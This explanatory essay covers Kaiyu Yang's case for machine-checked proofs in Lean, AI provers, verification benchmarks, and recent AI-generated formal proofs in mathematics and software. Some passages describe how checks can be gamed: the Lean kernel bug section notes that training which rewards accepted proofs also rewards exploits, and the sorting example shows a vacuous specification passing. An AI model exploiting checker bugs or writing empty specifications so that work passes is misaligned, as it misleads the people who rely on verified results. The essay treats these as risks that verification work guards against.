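# Kaiyu Yang's argument that formal verification makes AI reasoning checkable and trustworthy

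## Kaiyu Yang's work and how a computer checks a proof

Kaiyu Yang is a machine-learning researcher who builds AI systems that write mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. He argues that this checking makes AI reasoning trustworthy in a way that fluent prose cannot. A language model may hallucinate an invalid step, but a proof checker will reject it even if it looks plausible. Yang (2023) summarized this as "No room for hallucination" on a slide in *LeanDojo*, a conference talk.

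Mathematicians normally check proofs by reading them. A published proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and experts sometimes disagree for years about whether the gaps can be filled. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof that a person or an AI system writes in a formal language. Coq (now renamed Rocq), Isabelle and Lean are the best known. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and most of Yang's recent work uses it.

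Lean's users share a library, mathlib. At the end of 2024 it held 161,483 theorems, according to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that sets out Yang's case most fully. The library now holds nearly 300,000, by Hales's count. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had generated in 11 days. Nobody is going to read those lines, so it matters how reliable the computer's check is.

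### A small proof, step by step

Yang and his co-authors introduce Lean with the theorem that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. The code below follows their example but uses the name `MyNat` because Lean already has a built-in `Nat`.

```
inductive MyNat where
  | zero : MyNat
  | succ : MyNat → MyNat

open MyNat

def add (m : MyNat) : MyNat → MyNat
  | zero   => m
  | succ n => succ (add m n)

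theorem add_zero (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [add]
    rw [ih]
```

The first block defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. The second block defines addition by recursion on the second number, with *m* + 0 equal to *m* and *m* + (*n* + 1) equal to the successor of *m* + *n*. The line beginning with `theorem` is the formal statement, and the definitions completely determine its meaning. Everything after `by` is the proof.

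With this definition, *n* + 0 = *n* follows immediately from the first case of `add`. Proving 0 + *n* = *n* requires induction, because `add` recurses on the second number, which here could be anything. The proof shows that the claim holds for zero, and that if it holds for some *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1.

The user writes the proof as a series of steps called tactics. Lean starts with the theorem as the goal, and each tactic either replaces a goal with simpler ones or proves it. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In the table, the symbol ⊢ separates what the user may assume from what they still have to prove.

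| Tactic | Goals that remain afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `⊢ add zero n = n` |
| `induction n` | `⊢ add zero zero = zero` and, given `ih : add zero k = k`, `⊢ add zero (succ k) = succ k` |
| `rfl` | given `ih : add zero k = k`, `⊢ add zero (succ k) = succ k` |
| `rw [add]` | given `ih : add zero k = k`, `⊢ succ (add zero k) = succ k` |
| `rw [ih]` | none |

The tactic `rfl` closes a goal whose two sides compute to the same thing. `rw` rewrites the goal using an equation, here first the definition of `add` and then the induction hypothesis, `ih`. A model that skipped the induction and typed `rfl` at the start would get an error message even though the theorem is true, because the two sides do not compute to the same thing while *n* is unknown.

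Longer proofs work the same way and use earlier results. Yang's 2023 talk includes a proof that gcd(*n*, *n*) = *n*, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The proof splits into two cases, *n* = 0, which is easy, and *n* = *k* + 1. In the second case, unfolding the definition of gcd produces the remainder of *k* + 1 divided by itself. One existing theorem turns that remainder into 0, and another proves the remaining goal, gcd(0, *k* + 1) = *k* + 1. The goals form a tree with tactics as its branches, and many AI provers search this tree by proposing a tactic, running it in Lean, and checking which goals Lean returns.

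### Why checking a proof is checking a type

In programming, a type is a label that lets a computer reject certain invalid expressions. `succ` has the type `MyNat → MyNat`, so `succ zero` is a valid expression of type `MyNat`, while `succ "hello"` has no type and Lean rejects it. Lean extends this to logic through the Curry–Howard correspondence, a systematic match between proofs and programs. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type.

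A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every *n* is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. In `add_zero`, the `induction` tactic builds such a function from a proof for zero and a method for turning a proof for *k* into a proof for *k* + 1. For *n* = 3, the function starts with the proof for zero and applies the method three times.

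Tactics are a convenient way to build one large expression. Lean passes the finished expression to its kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel uses fixed rules to compute the expression's type and compares that type with the theorem's statement. If the induction step had proved something slightly different from what the theorem needs, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

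The kernel only checks such expressions. According to the Lean manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, because whatever the tactic produces still has to pass the kernel. The kernel also applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a program generating random text. Yang's argument depends on this separation between finding a proof and checking it, because it means the reader does not have to trust the insight or guesswork that produced the proof.

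### What the reader still has to trust

The reader still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement, including the definitions behind it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes the guarantee as the kernel having accepted a proof that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The guarantee is therefore conditional on what those definitions say. Suppose the definition of `add` in the example were changed to ignore its first number and return the second. Then `add zero n = n` would still hold, `rfl` would prove it in one step, and Lean would show the same tick mark. The theorem would be valid even though the function was not addition. Only a person reading the definition can connect `add` with the addition taught in school. That takes a few seconds here, but for some research theorems it means reading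 thousands of lines.

Axioms are easier to inspect, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs just three. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another picks an element from any type that has one. The third applies when elements are grouped by a relation, and makes the groups of any two related elements equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Lean users write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and it also appears on the list as an axiom. Checking the list is useful because the editor can show tick marks beside a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. As for the underlying logic, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's. It also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory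 with some additional axioms about infinite sets, so a mathematician who already trusts set theory has little more to accept.

The kernel is ordinary software, and several bugs were found in it in 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one argument in an unusual kind of definition, which let a user prove a contradiction and hence any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, by exploiting an unrelated bug in that kernel. Further fixes to Lean's kernel followed in August, some for flaws that OpenAI's internal models had found,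 according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

De Moura stresses that the July bug was a programming mistake and left Lean's logic intact. Normal Lean code could not trigger it. Someone had to bypass the usual front end and send the definition straight to the kernel, which an honest author would be unlikely to do by accident. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards exploits, and Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For such cases they recommend a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the proved theorem with a statement the user wrote separately. The Collatz bug worked even against comparator, as the developers acknowledged in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

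They have since responded by adding more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional ones, and that a single command runs a proof through all of them. The AI model Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so the argument is partly circular. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. A false proof could still be accepted, but it would now have to get past several separately built programs, which puts Lean in a far stronger position than it was in last July.

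In principle, a reader can also rerun the check instead of trusting someone else's report. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He writes on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

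### Testing, and models that grade themselves

Programmers usually gain confidence in code by testing it. Getting the right answer from `add zero n` for the first million values of *n* would not prove that the next value works, while the theorem covers every natural number. But testing runs the real program on a real machine and needs no formal statement beyond the expected answers. A proof about software first requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do.

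Another easy alternative is to ask a language model whether the reasoning is correct. Yang and colleagues reviewed the research on this in 2024 and found mixed results, with a growing body of work suggesting that models struggled to verify their own output without outside feedback. Models have improved enormously since then, so that evidence is dated. But a model's verdict on a proof still differs in kind from a computer's formal check, because the verdict is another prediction, it may reflect the same blind spot that produced the error, and no command can list the assumptions behind it.

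OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 offers a modest real-world comparison. According to Xena, around 45% of them came with Lean code, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, all without such code. A kernel catches sign errors that break a proof. But three retractions among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low count so far, which suggests that AI's reasoning in ordinary language and notation is often sound without a kernel to check it.

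### From CoqGym to MiroMind

Yang has worked on both kinds of checking. He studied computer science and mathematics at Tsinghua University and earned his doctorate at Princeton under Jia Deng. In 2019, he and Deng released CoqGym, a dataset for theorem proving in proof assistants, and ASTactic, a neural network that generated tactics for Coq. Yang's homepage describes CoqGym as one of the first large datasets of its kind.

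NLProofS, a system from 2022, reasons in plain English. It takes a hypothesis and supporting facts and builds a tree of steps from the facts to the hypothesis. No kernel can check English sentences, so Yang, Deng and Danqi Chen trained a second model to score whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and used those scores to guide the search. In the 2024 position paper, Yang and his co-authors concede that verifiers like this one improved performance and made answers more faithful but could not guarantee that the reasoning was valid.

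As a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, Yang returned to proof assistants with LeanDojo (2023), an open-source toolkit for training language models to prove theorems in Lean. He then joined Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) and contributed to several more systems for writing formal proofs and to a benchmark for code that comes with a proof of correctness.

On March 12, 2026, MiroMind (2026), an AI company in Redwood City, California, announced that Yang was joining from Meta to lead its new Verifiable AI Lab. His homepage and Meta's staff profile, *Kaiyu Yang*, list Meta as his employer, but both are undated and such pages often go out of date, so MiroMind is more likely his current employer.

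In a press release, MiroMind says the lab aims to pursue "verifiable reasoning" and "verifiable generation" and apply them to code, mathematical proofs and complex reasoning tasks, with correctness guarantees that a machine can check. The company also wants to serve fields including healthcare, finance and law. In mathematics, the statement to prove is usually available before the work begins, but for a diagnosis or a contract dispute, someone would first have to write it.

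## Yang's case for machine-checked proofs, and the case for informal reasoning

At the end of 2024, language models could solve high-school competition problems, and nobody knew whether the same methods would carry them into research mathematics. Labs trained these models on mathematical text and worked solutions, which Yang and colleagues call the informal approach. Their main example is NuminaMath, which won a contest in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 new high-school problems. Its developers had built a dataset of 860,000 problems with solutions. The position paper argues that advanced mathematics would need something more, and the argument has four premises:

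1. Advanced mathematics offers little training data. School problems and their solutions are all over the internet, but a new research problem has few solved relatives, almost by definition.
2. The answers in advanced mathematics are usually proofs. A computer can compare a number with an answer key. Almost all problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination have numerical answers, and none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.
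3. Language models invent plausible but false steps, and they are bad at finding the errors in their own work.
4. A formal system gives automatic feedback on every attempt, which a model can learn from, and a strict check of the finished proof.

A model has little to learn from if solved examples are scarce and nobody can mark new attempts quickly. Human experts can't do all the marking because they are slow to check difficult proofs and sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct, as they have over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Lean can mark millions of attempts. Yang and his co-authors compare this with chess and Go, where fixed rules let AI systems learn from their own games, though they admit that mathematics has infinitely many positions and moves.

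The 2024 paper's abstract calls formal reasoning "indispensable" for taking AI to the next level in mathematics. A February 2026 article by Yang and his co-authors in *Communications of the ACM* used the milder phrase "important complement". The two claims need different evidence, because a complement only has to add something useful, while formal reasoning is indispensable only if models can't get as far without it. Neither article proposes replacing informal reasoning, and the main text of the 2024 paper already described the two approaches as complementary, so the later wording is a smaller change in position than it appears.

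Yang and his coauthors also saw where their argument might fail. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that spent more computation on reasoning before it answered, and developers could combine such a model with a neural network trained to spot mistakes. The paper left open whether this combination would work for advanced mathematics, but it has since worked far better than the paper's premises would suggest.

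### How LeanDojo and ReProver search for a proof

Yang's 2023 LeanDojo project shows how a proof assistant gives feedback in practice. The toolkit extracts training data from existing Lean proofs, including the goal before each tactic and the earlier theorems the tactic uses. It also lets a program send tactics to Lean and read the response. Yang and his co-authors used it to build a prover called ReProver.

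No algorithm can settle every statement in a language as expressive as Lean's, so a prover has to make good guesses. It has to guess, for example, which of mathlib's many theorems to use, so ReProver starts by retrieving lemmas. A neural network turns the current goal and each available lemma into a list of numbers, and the program selects the lemmas whose lists are most similar to the goal's.

In the proof that gcd(*n*, *n*) = *n*, for example, a good retriever will find the lemma `mod_self`, which turns the remainder of *k* + 1 divided by itself into 0. A second network takes the goal and the retrieved lemmas and generates several tactics, perhaps including `rw [mod_self]`. The program then runs them in Lean. If a tactic uses a lemma that doesn't exist or doesn't fit the goal, Lean returns an error and the program drops that tactic. If the tactic works, Lean returns the new goal.

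ReProver next expands the goal in the resulting tree that it reached through the tactics to which its network assigned the highest probability. It repeats this step until no goals remain or time runs out. A bad guess only wastes some computation.

The project's benchmark contains 98,734 theorems and their proofs from mathlib. With a random split into training and test sets, a model could do well by remembering the proofs of similar theorems, so the developers also made a harder split, in which every test proof uses at least one lemma that no training proof uses. The position paper points out that this is closer to real work, because mathematicians entering a new area keep building on lemmas they have just proved.

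ReProver proved about 51% of the test theorems in the random split but only 26% in the harder one. Without retrieval, the same kind of model proved about 48% and 23%, so retrieval added only three or four percentage points. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, proved 29% and 7%, and `tidy`, a conventional automated tactic, proved 24% and 5%. A system that could prove a quarter of such theorems was good in 2023, but these results are now dated, since AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem three years later.

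### Turning accepted proofs into training data

ReProver learned from human-written proofs, which doesn't solve the shortage of data. To generate more data, developers use expert iteration. A model attempts a large set of unsolved problems, Lean checks the attempts, and the developers train the model on the proofs that pass. The improved model then tries the remaining problems. Nobody has to write a solution or mark an answer, and an invalid proof almost never gets into the training set.

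Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method and in 2024 became the first AI to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yang and colleagues treat AlphaProof as their best evidence. They also report that the gains from expert iteration tended to shrink after a few rounds. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it needs new ones that it can only just solve.

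Rejected attempts are useful too. The system COPRA adds Lean's error messages and some earlier wrong guesses to the language model's next prompt, so that the model is less likely to repeat them. Yang later co-authored Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025), whose developers generated problems of gradually increasing difficulty, trained the model on proofs that Lean accepted, and taught it to revise failed proofs using the error messages.

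However, Lean's feedback shows only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. This is a large gap, and the position paper calls it an unsolved problem. A mathematician can often tell from a half-finished proof that the approach is hopeless, while Lean reports only that some goals remain. The model still has to judge whether an idea is promising, and it may well do that better in ordinary mathematical language.

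### What models achieved without formal proofs

In April 2025, it was still easy to be pessimistic about models that worked without a proof assistant. In an exchange on the Lean community's chat forum, Kevin Buzzard mentioned yet another paper in which such models "perform abysmally", this time on a fairly simple mathematical task (Rute and Buzzard, 2025).

Three months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Informal reasoning had surpassed AlphaProof, the position paper's best example, about seven months after the paper appeared. At the 2024 contest, people had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which took days to solve some of them.

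Research mathematics followed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". All seven are experts in formalization, so they have no obvious reason to overpraise the informal approach. They were responding to OpenAI's October release of papers, more than half of which had no Lean code.

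Informal reasoning also has a practical advantage. A model can discuss any mathematical object that people have described, while a Lean proof can't begin until someone has defined the objects in Lean. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, which currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib just to state formally. But this advantage is shrinking as AI gets better at writing the missing definitions. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic's model had to develop whole areas of number theory in Lean on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem.

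Learned verifiers, models that look for errors in informal reasoning, have also improved. An early one from OpenAI scored partial solutions to grade-school word problems, and choosing solutions by score made the answers much more accurate. A recent case involved a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the draft on November 20, 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

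This is only one case, but it is strong evidence against the claim that models can't check proofs. The 2024 paper mostly studied models checking their own work, which is harder than checking another model's, and a developer can easily ask one model to check another. Developers can also train models on such verifiers' judgments, so the difficulty of grading proofs is no longer by itself a sufficient reason to use Lean.

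The shortage of data has also mattered less than Yang and his co-authors expected. It's hard to say how much less, because AI companies publish little about their training methods, and formal proofs may have supplied some of the training signal even for models that answer in ordinary language. Still, formal reasoning now looks like an "important complement" to the other ways models learn mathematics, and "indispensable" seems too strong.

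The case for a strict final check has held up much better. A person can confirm an error that a learned verifier points out, but when the verifier finds none, the reader can't easily tell whether the proof is right or the verifier missed something. AI companies seem to see the value of a stricter check for their biggest results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, and had already put the result fully into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

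### The Riemann hypothesis

On the day Vakil posted Masullo's draft, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the standard estimate. In its usual form, it says that every input where the Riemann zeta function equals zero is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part 1/2.

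Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length at 60,000 pages, which is still too long for anyone to referee.

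A person and a model worked on the proof together for months. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) retells Alpöge's account, he started in an easier setting and then steered the search towards a setting that offered a chance of combining two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This sounds a lot like informal mathematics, and it would fit the division of labour that Yang and his co-authors recommend, with informal reasoning to find the ideas and a formal system to check the result.

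Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code on the day of its release and published a log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It followed four questions that Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier for any AI-written Lean proof.

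| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Volunteers put mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. |
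| Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's official kernel and several separately written checkers all accepted the exported proof. |

Sutherland also checked for less obvious problems. He listed the axioms behind the code's five main theorems, in case it relied on an extra assumption, and found only Lean's three standard ones. He compared every mathlib file byte for byte with the official version, because an altered copy could have changed what the statement meant. The volunteers ran the final checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, in case something in the original interfered with the checkers.

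Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, and Claude wrote much of con-leche, one of the checkers. This would be worrying if everything depended on con-leche, but other programmers independently wrote Lean's kernel and a checker called nanoda, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them again. For the proof to be wrong, a false step would have to get past all of these programs. Last summer's kernel bugs show that a false proof can get past two of them. However, con-leche's developer, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

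So there is very good reason to believe the proof, even though nobody has followed all of it. Readers would usually have had to trust Alpöge's reputation, or a few referees who had each read a part. Here they need only understand the statement, which is a few lines long, and trust programs that independent people have tested against each other. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, since experts had agreed on its formal statement before anyone had a proof to offer.

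Mathematicians learn very little from the check about why the hypothesis is true. Buzzard had described this problem seven weeks before Alpöge's release, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He wrote that AI's deepest proofs often came with "super-human confidence" in their correctness but little clue to where the ideas came from, or even which ideas were new. He cited a complaint by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze about elliptic curves, equations whose rank measures how rich a supply of rational solutions they have. When two mathematicians found a curve of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came as bare equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

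Torres reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that extracting the ideas from Alpöge's code will take years. Mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than √*x* · log *x* / 8π for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. Mathematicians can now use that bound without assuming the hypothesis, even if they haven't read the new proof.

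## Extending the argument from mathematics to software

A proof assistant can check a proof about a program just as it checks a proof about numbers. The program's specification serves as the formal statement. Programmers have known how to do this for decades but have rarely done it, because the proofs took so much work. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), whose developers proved that 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof, and roughly half a working day, for every line of C.

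Very few programs justify such an expense. Yang and his co-authors expect AI to supply the labour, because a model's wrong guesses do no harm if a checker rejects them. Kleppmann (2025) adds in *Prediction* that AI also increases the need for proofs, since people would otherwise have to review all the code it writes. *Position* (Yang and Poesia, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, describes formal reasoning as "indispensable" for future AI in both mathematics and software verification. The word fits software somewhat better, because an attacker will search for the one input on which a program fails, while mathematicians can often accept a proof that is very probably right.

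### Code, specification and proof

In verifiable generation, an AI receives a request in ordinary language and produces code, a specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A proof assistant checks the proof, but the user still has to check that the specification describes what they want.

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the AI specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program passes:

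```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem requires every number in the output to be no larger than the numbers after it. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so a single library lemma, `List.Pairwise.nil`, proves the theorem, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

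The specification needs a second condition: the output must contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as before. In Lean this is `(mySort xs).Perm xs`, where `Perm` is short for permutation. Here is how the two conditions apply to some possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order? | Exactly the input's items? |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No, one 3 is missing |
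| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

For any list of whole numbers, only one output satisfies both conditions. But the conditions don't limit running time, so they allow a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers. And if a user sorts invoices by date, two from the same day may come out in either order, which might matter to an accountant.

Software can catch some empty specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes a test for Dafny, a language in which programmers attach conditions to their code and a verifier tries to prove them. The test requires at least one condition on a program's result to use a predicate or function from the separate specification. This catches programs whose conditions don't constrain their results. But the paper acknowledges that the test misses a predicate that is true of every input. It would also miss the incomplete sorting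 specification.

### How VERINA scores the three tasks

Yang co-authored *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can produce all three parts. It contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean, 108 adapted from two existing Dafny datasets and 81 from students' coursework. Each task comes with an English description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. The median program is nine lines long and the median specification four, though the longest specification has 62 lines, more than any of the programs.

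One task is to remove the item at position *k* from a list. Its specification has a pre-condition, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a post-condition, which relates the output to the input. The pre-condition here is that *k* is smaller than the length of the list. The post-condition is that the output is one item shorter, with the items before position *k* unchanged and the later ones moved one place to the left.

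Code is the easiest part to score, because the benchmark simply runs it on the tests. Lean checks the proofs, and any proof containing `sorry` fails. Specifications are harder, since two correct ones can look quite different, so the benchmark compares what they allow. If Q is the reference post-condition and Q′ is the model's, then for every valid input *x* and every output *y*:

- Q′ is sound if Q′(*x*, *y*) implies Q(*x*, *y*), so that it allows no wrong outputs.
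- Q′ is complete if Q(*x*, *y*) implies Q′(*x*, *y*), so that it allows every right output.

"The output is in order" is a complete but unsound post-condition for sorting. For pre-conditions the implications are reversed, because having to handle more inputs is a stricter requirement on the program. In the removal task, a pre-condition of *k* < length − 1 is unsound, since the program would not have to handle the last item.

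The evaluator first runs an AI prover on these implications. If the prover fails, the evaluator tries to refute them with the tests, which include both correct and deliberately wrong outputs. Some implications are neither proved nor refuted, so the specification scores have error bars.

OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model overall. With one attempt per task, the top scores for such models were:

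| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 72.6% |
| Write the specification | 52.3% |
| Prove that the reference code meets the reference specification | 4.9% |
| Write both code and specification correctly | 41.2% |
| Write both correctly and prove the code correct | 3.2% |

In the last row, the model had to prove its code correct against the reference specification. Otherwise it could have written a specification that only restated its code, which would make the proof trivial.

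Goedel-Prover-V2, the specialized prover that Yang also worked on, scored 11.2% on the proof task. Letting models revise their proofs up to 64 times in response to Lean's error messages raised the success rate to as much as 20.1% and worked better than the same number of fresh attempts. Lean's feedback was useful, which is consistent with Yang's argument, but proofs were still by far the models' weakest area.

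Ye and his co-authors also tested whether a reference specification helps models write code, and whether reference code helps them write specifications. Models wrote better code when given the specification, but the code barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse. A good specification therefore has some value even if nobody proves that the code satisfies it.

### Better provers in 2026

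Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers, later overcame the weakness in proofs, solving 187 of the 189 problems (99%), according to ZenML. Summify's *Code Marena*, a video summary that garbles the benchmark's name, describes the achievement as "code with proof generation". The score therefore covers proofs and perhaps code, but neither description suggests that it covers writing specifications.

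It is unclear whether Axiom's prover received the reference code along with the reference specification or had to write the code itself. If it received the code, the right comparison is with o3's 4.9%. If it had to write the code, the 3.2% for the full task is a closer comparison. The improvement is very large either way, but it doesn't show how much better models have become at the task where o3 scored 52.3%.

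VERINA's programs are tiny, and its developers warned that it does not represent real verification projects. Larger projects offer similar evidence. In February 2026 the start-up Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and verified the translation. People spent about two days on the work, which the company estimated would take 2.75 person-years by hand. A Microsoft team is using Lean to verify the ordinary Rust code that engineers write for SymCrypt, a cryptographic library. Son Ho of the SymCrypt team says in slides from Lean (2026) that they are verifying code faster than they can write it.

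### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

The largest test so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The teams avoided writing a new specification for every library by starting from existing tests.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library already had small test programs that pass an input to its code. Anthropic and Theorem turned the observation that a test program hasn't crashed yet into a formal statement that it never will. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 such test programs,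 Claude proved that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them. The project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That makes 33 lines of proof per instruction, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. Proofs take much less work with AI, but they aren't shorter. The comparison with seL4 makes AI look better than it should, however, because seL4's developers proved that their kernel does the right thing, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash.

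A proof attempt fails if the program has a relevant bug, so trying to prove a program correct can also reveal bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow, a classic security hole, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

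The guarantee has several limits, which EconoTimes also reports:

- It covers the code that the 239 test programs run, and the libraries may have bugs elsewhere.
- It assumes a single-threaded program, so it excludes errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.
- It concerns programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves.
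- Claude couldn't prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those that remain, along with some of the proofs, and has invited others to check the work.

Most servers and PCs use x86 processors rather than RISC-V, but this gap may close soon. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering a Linux process running a complete x86 program, which Zellic and V12 believe is the first of its kind. Like Anthropic and Theorem, they worked on compiled machine code, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine the result.

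"Never crashes" is a convenient specification because it suits almost any program and nobody disagrees with it. But it is very weak, since a program that exits immediately satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. This is a small worry for a library that people have used for years, but it is a good reason to read Claude's patches. For new code, a proof that it never crashes would not show that it does its job.

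According to OpenNET, Claude did prove something stronger in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data-compression format, follows the published standard. Claude could work from that standard's detailed description of correct behaviour, which engineers had agreed on in 1996, but most software has no such description.

### Deciding what to prove

Critics of the current enthusiasm mostly accept that AI can now write the proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling the software. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells that expertise, but their example is fair. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalize a toolkit for building AI agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed changes, fixing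 bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events).

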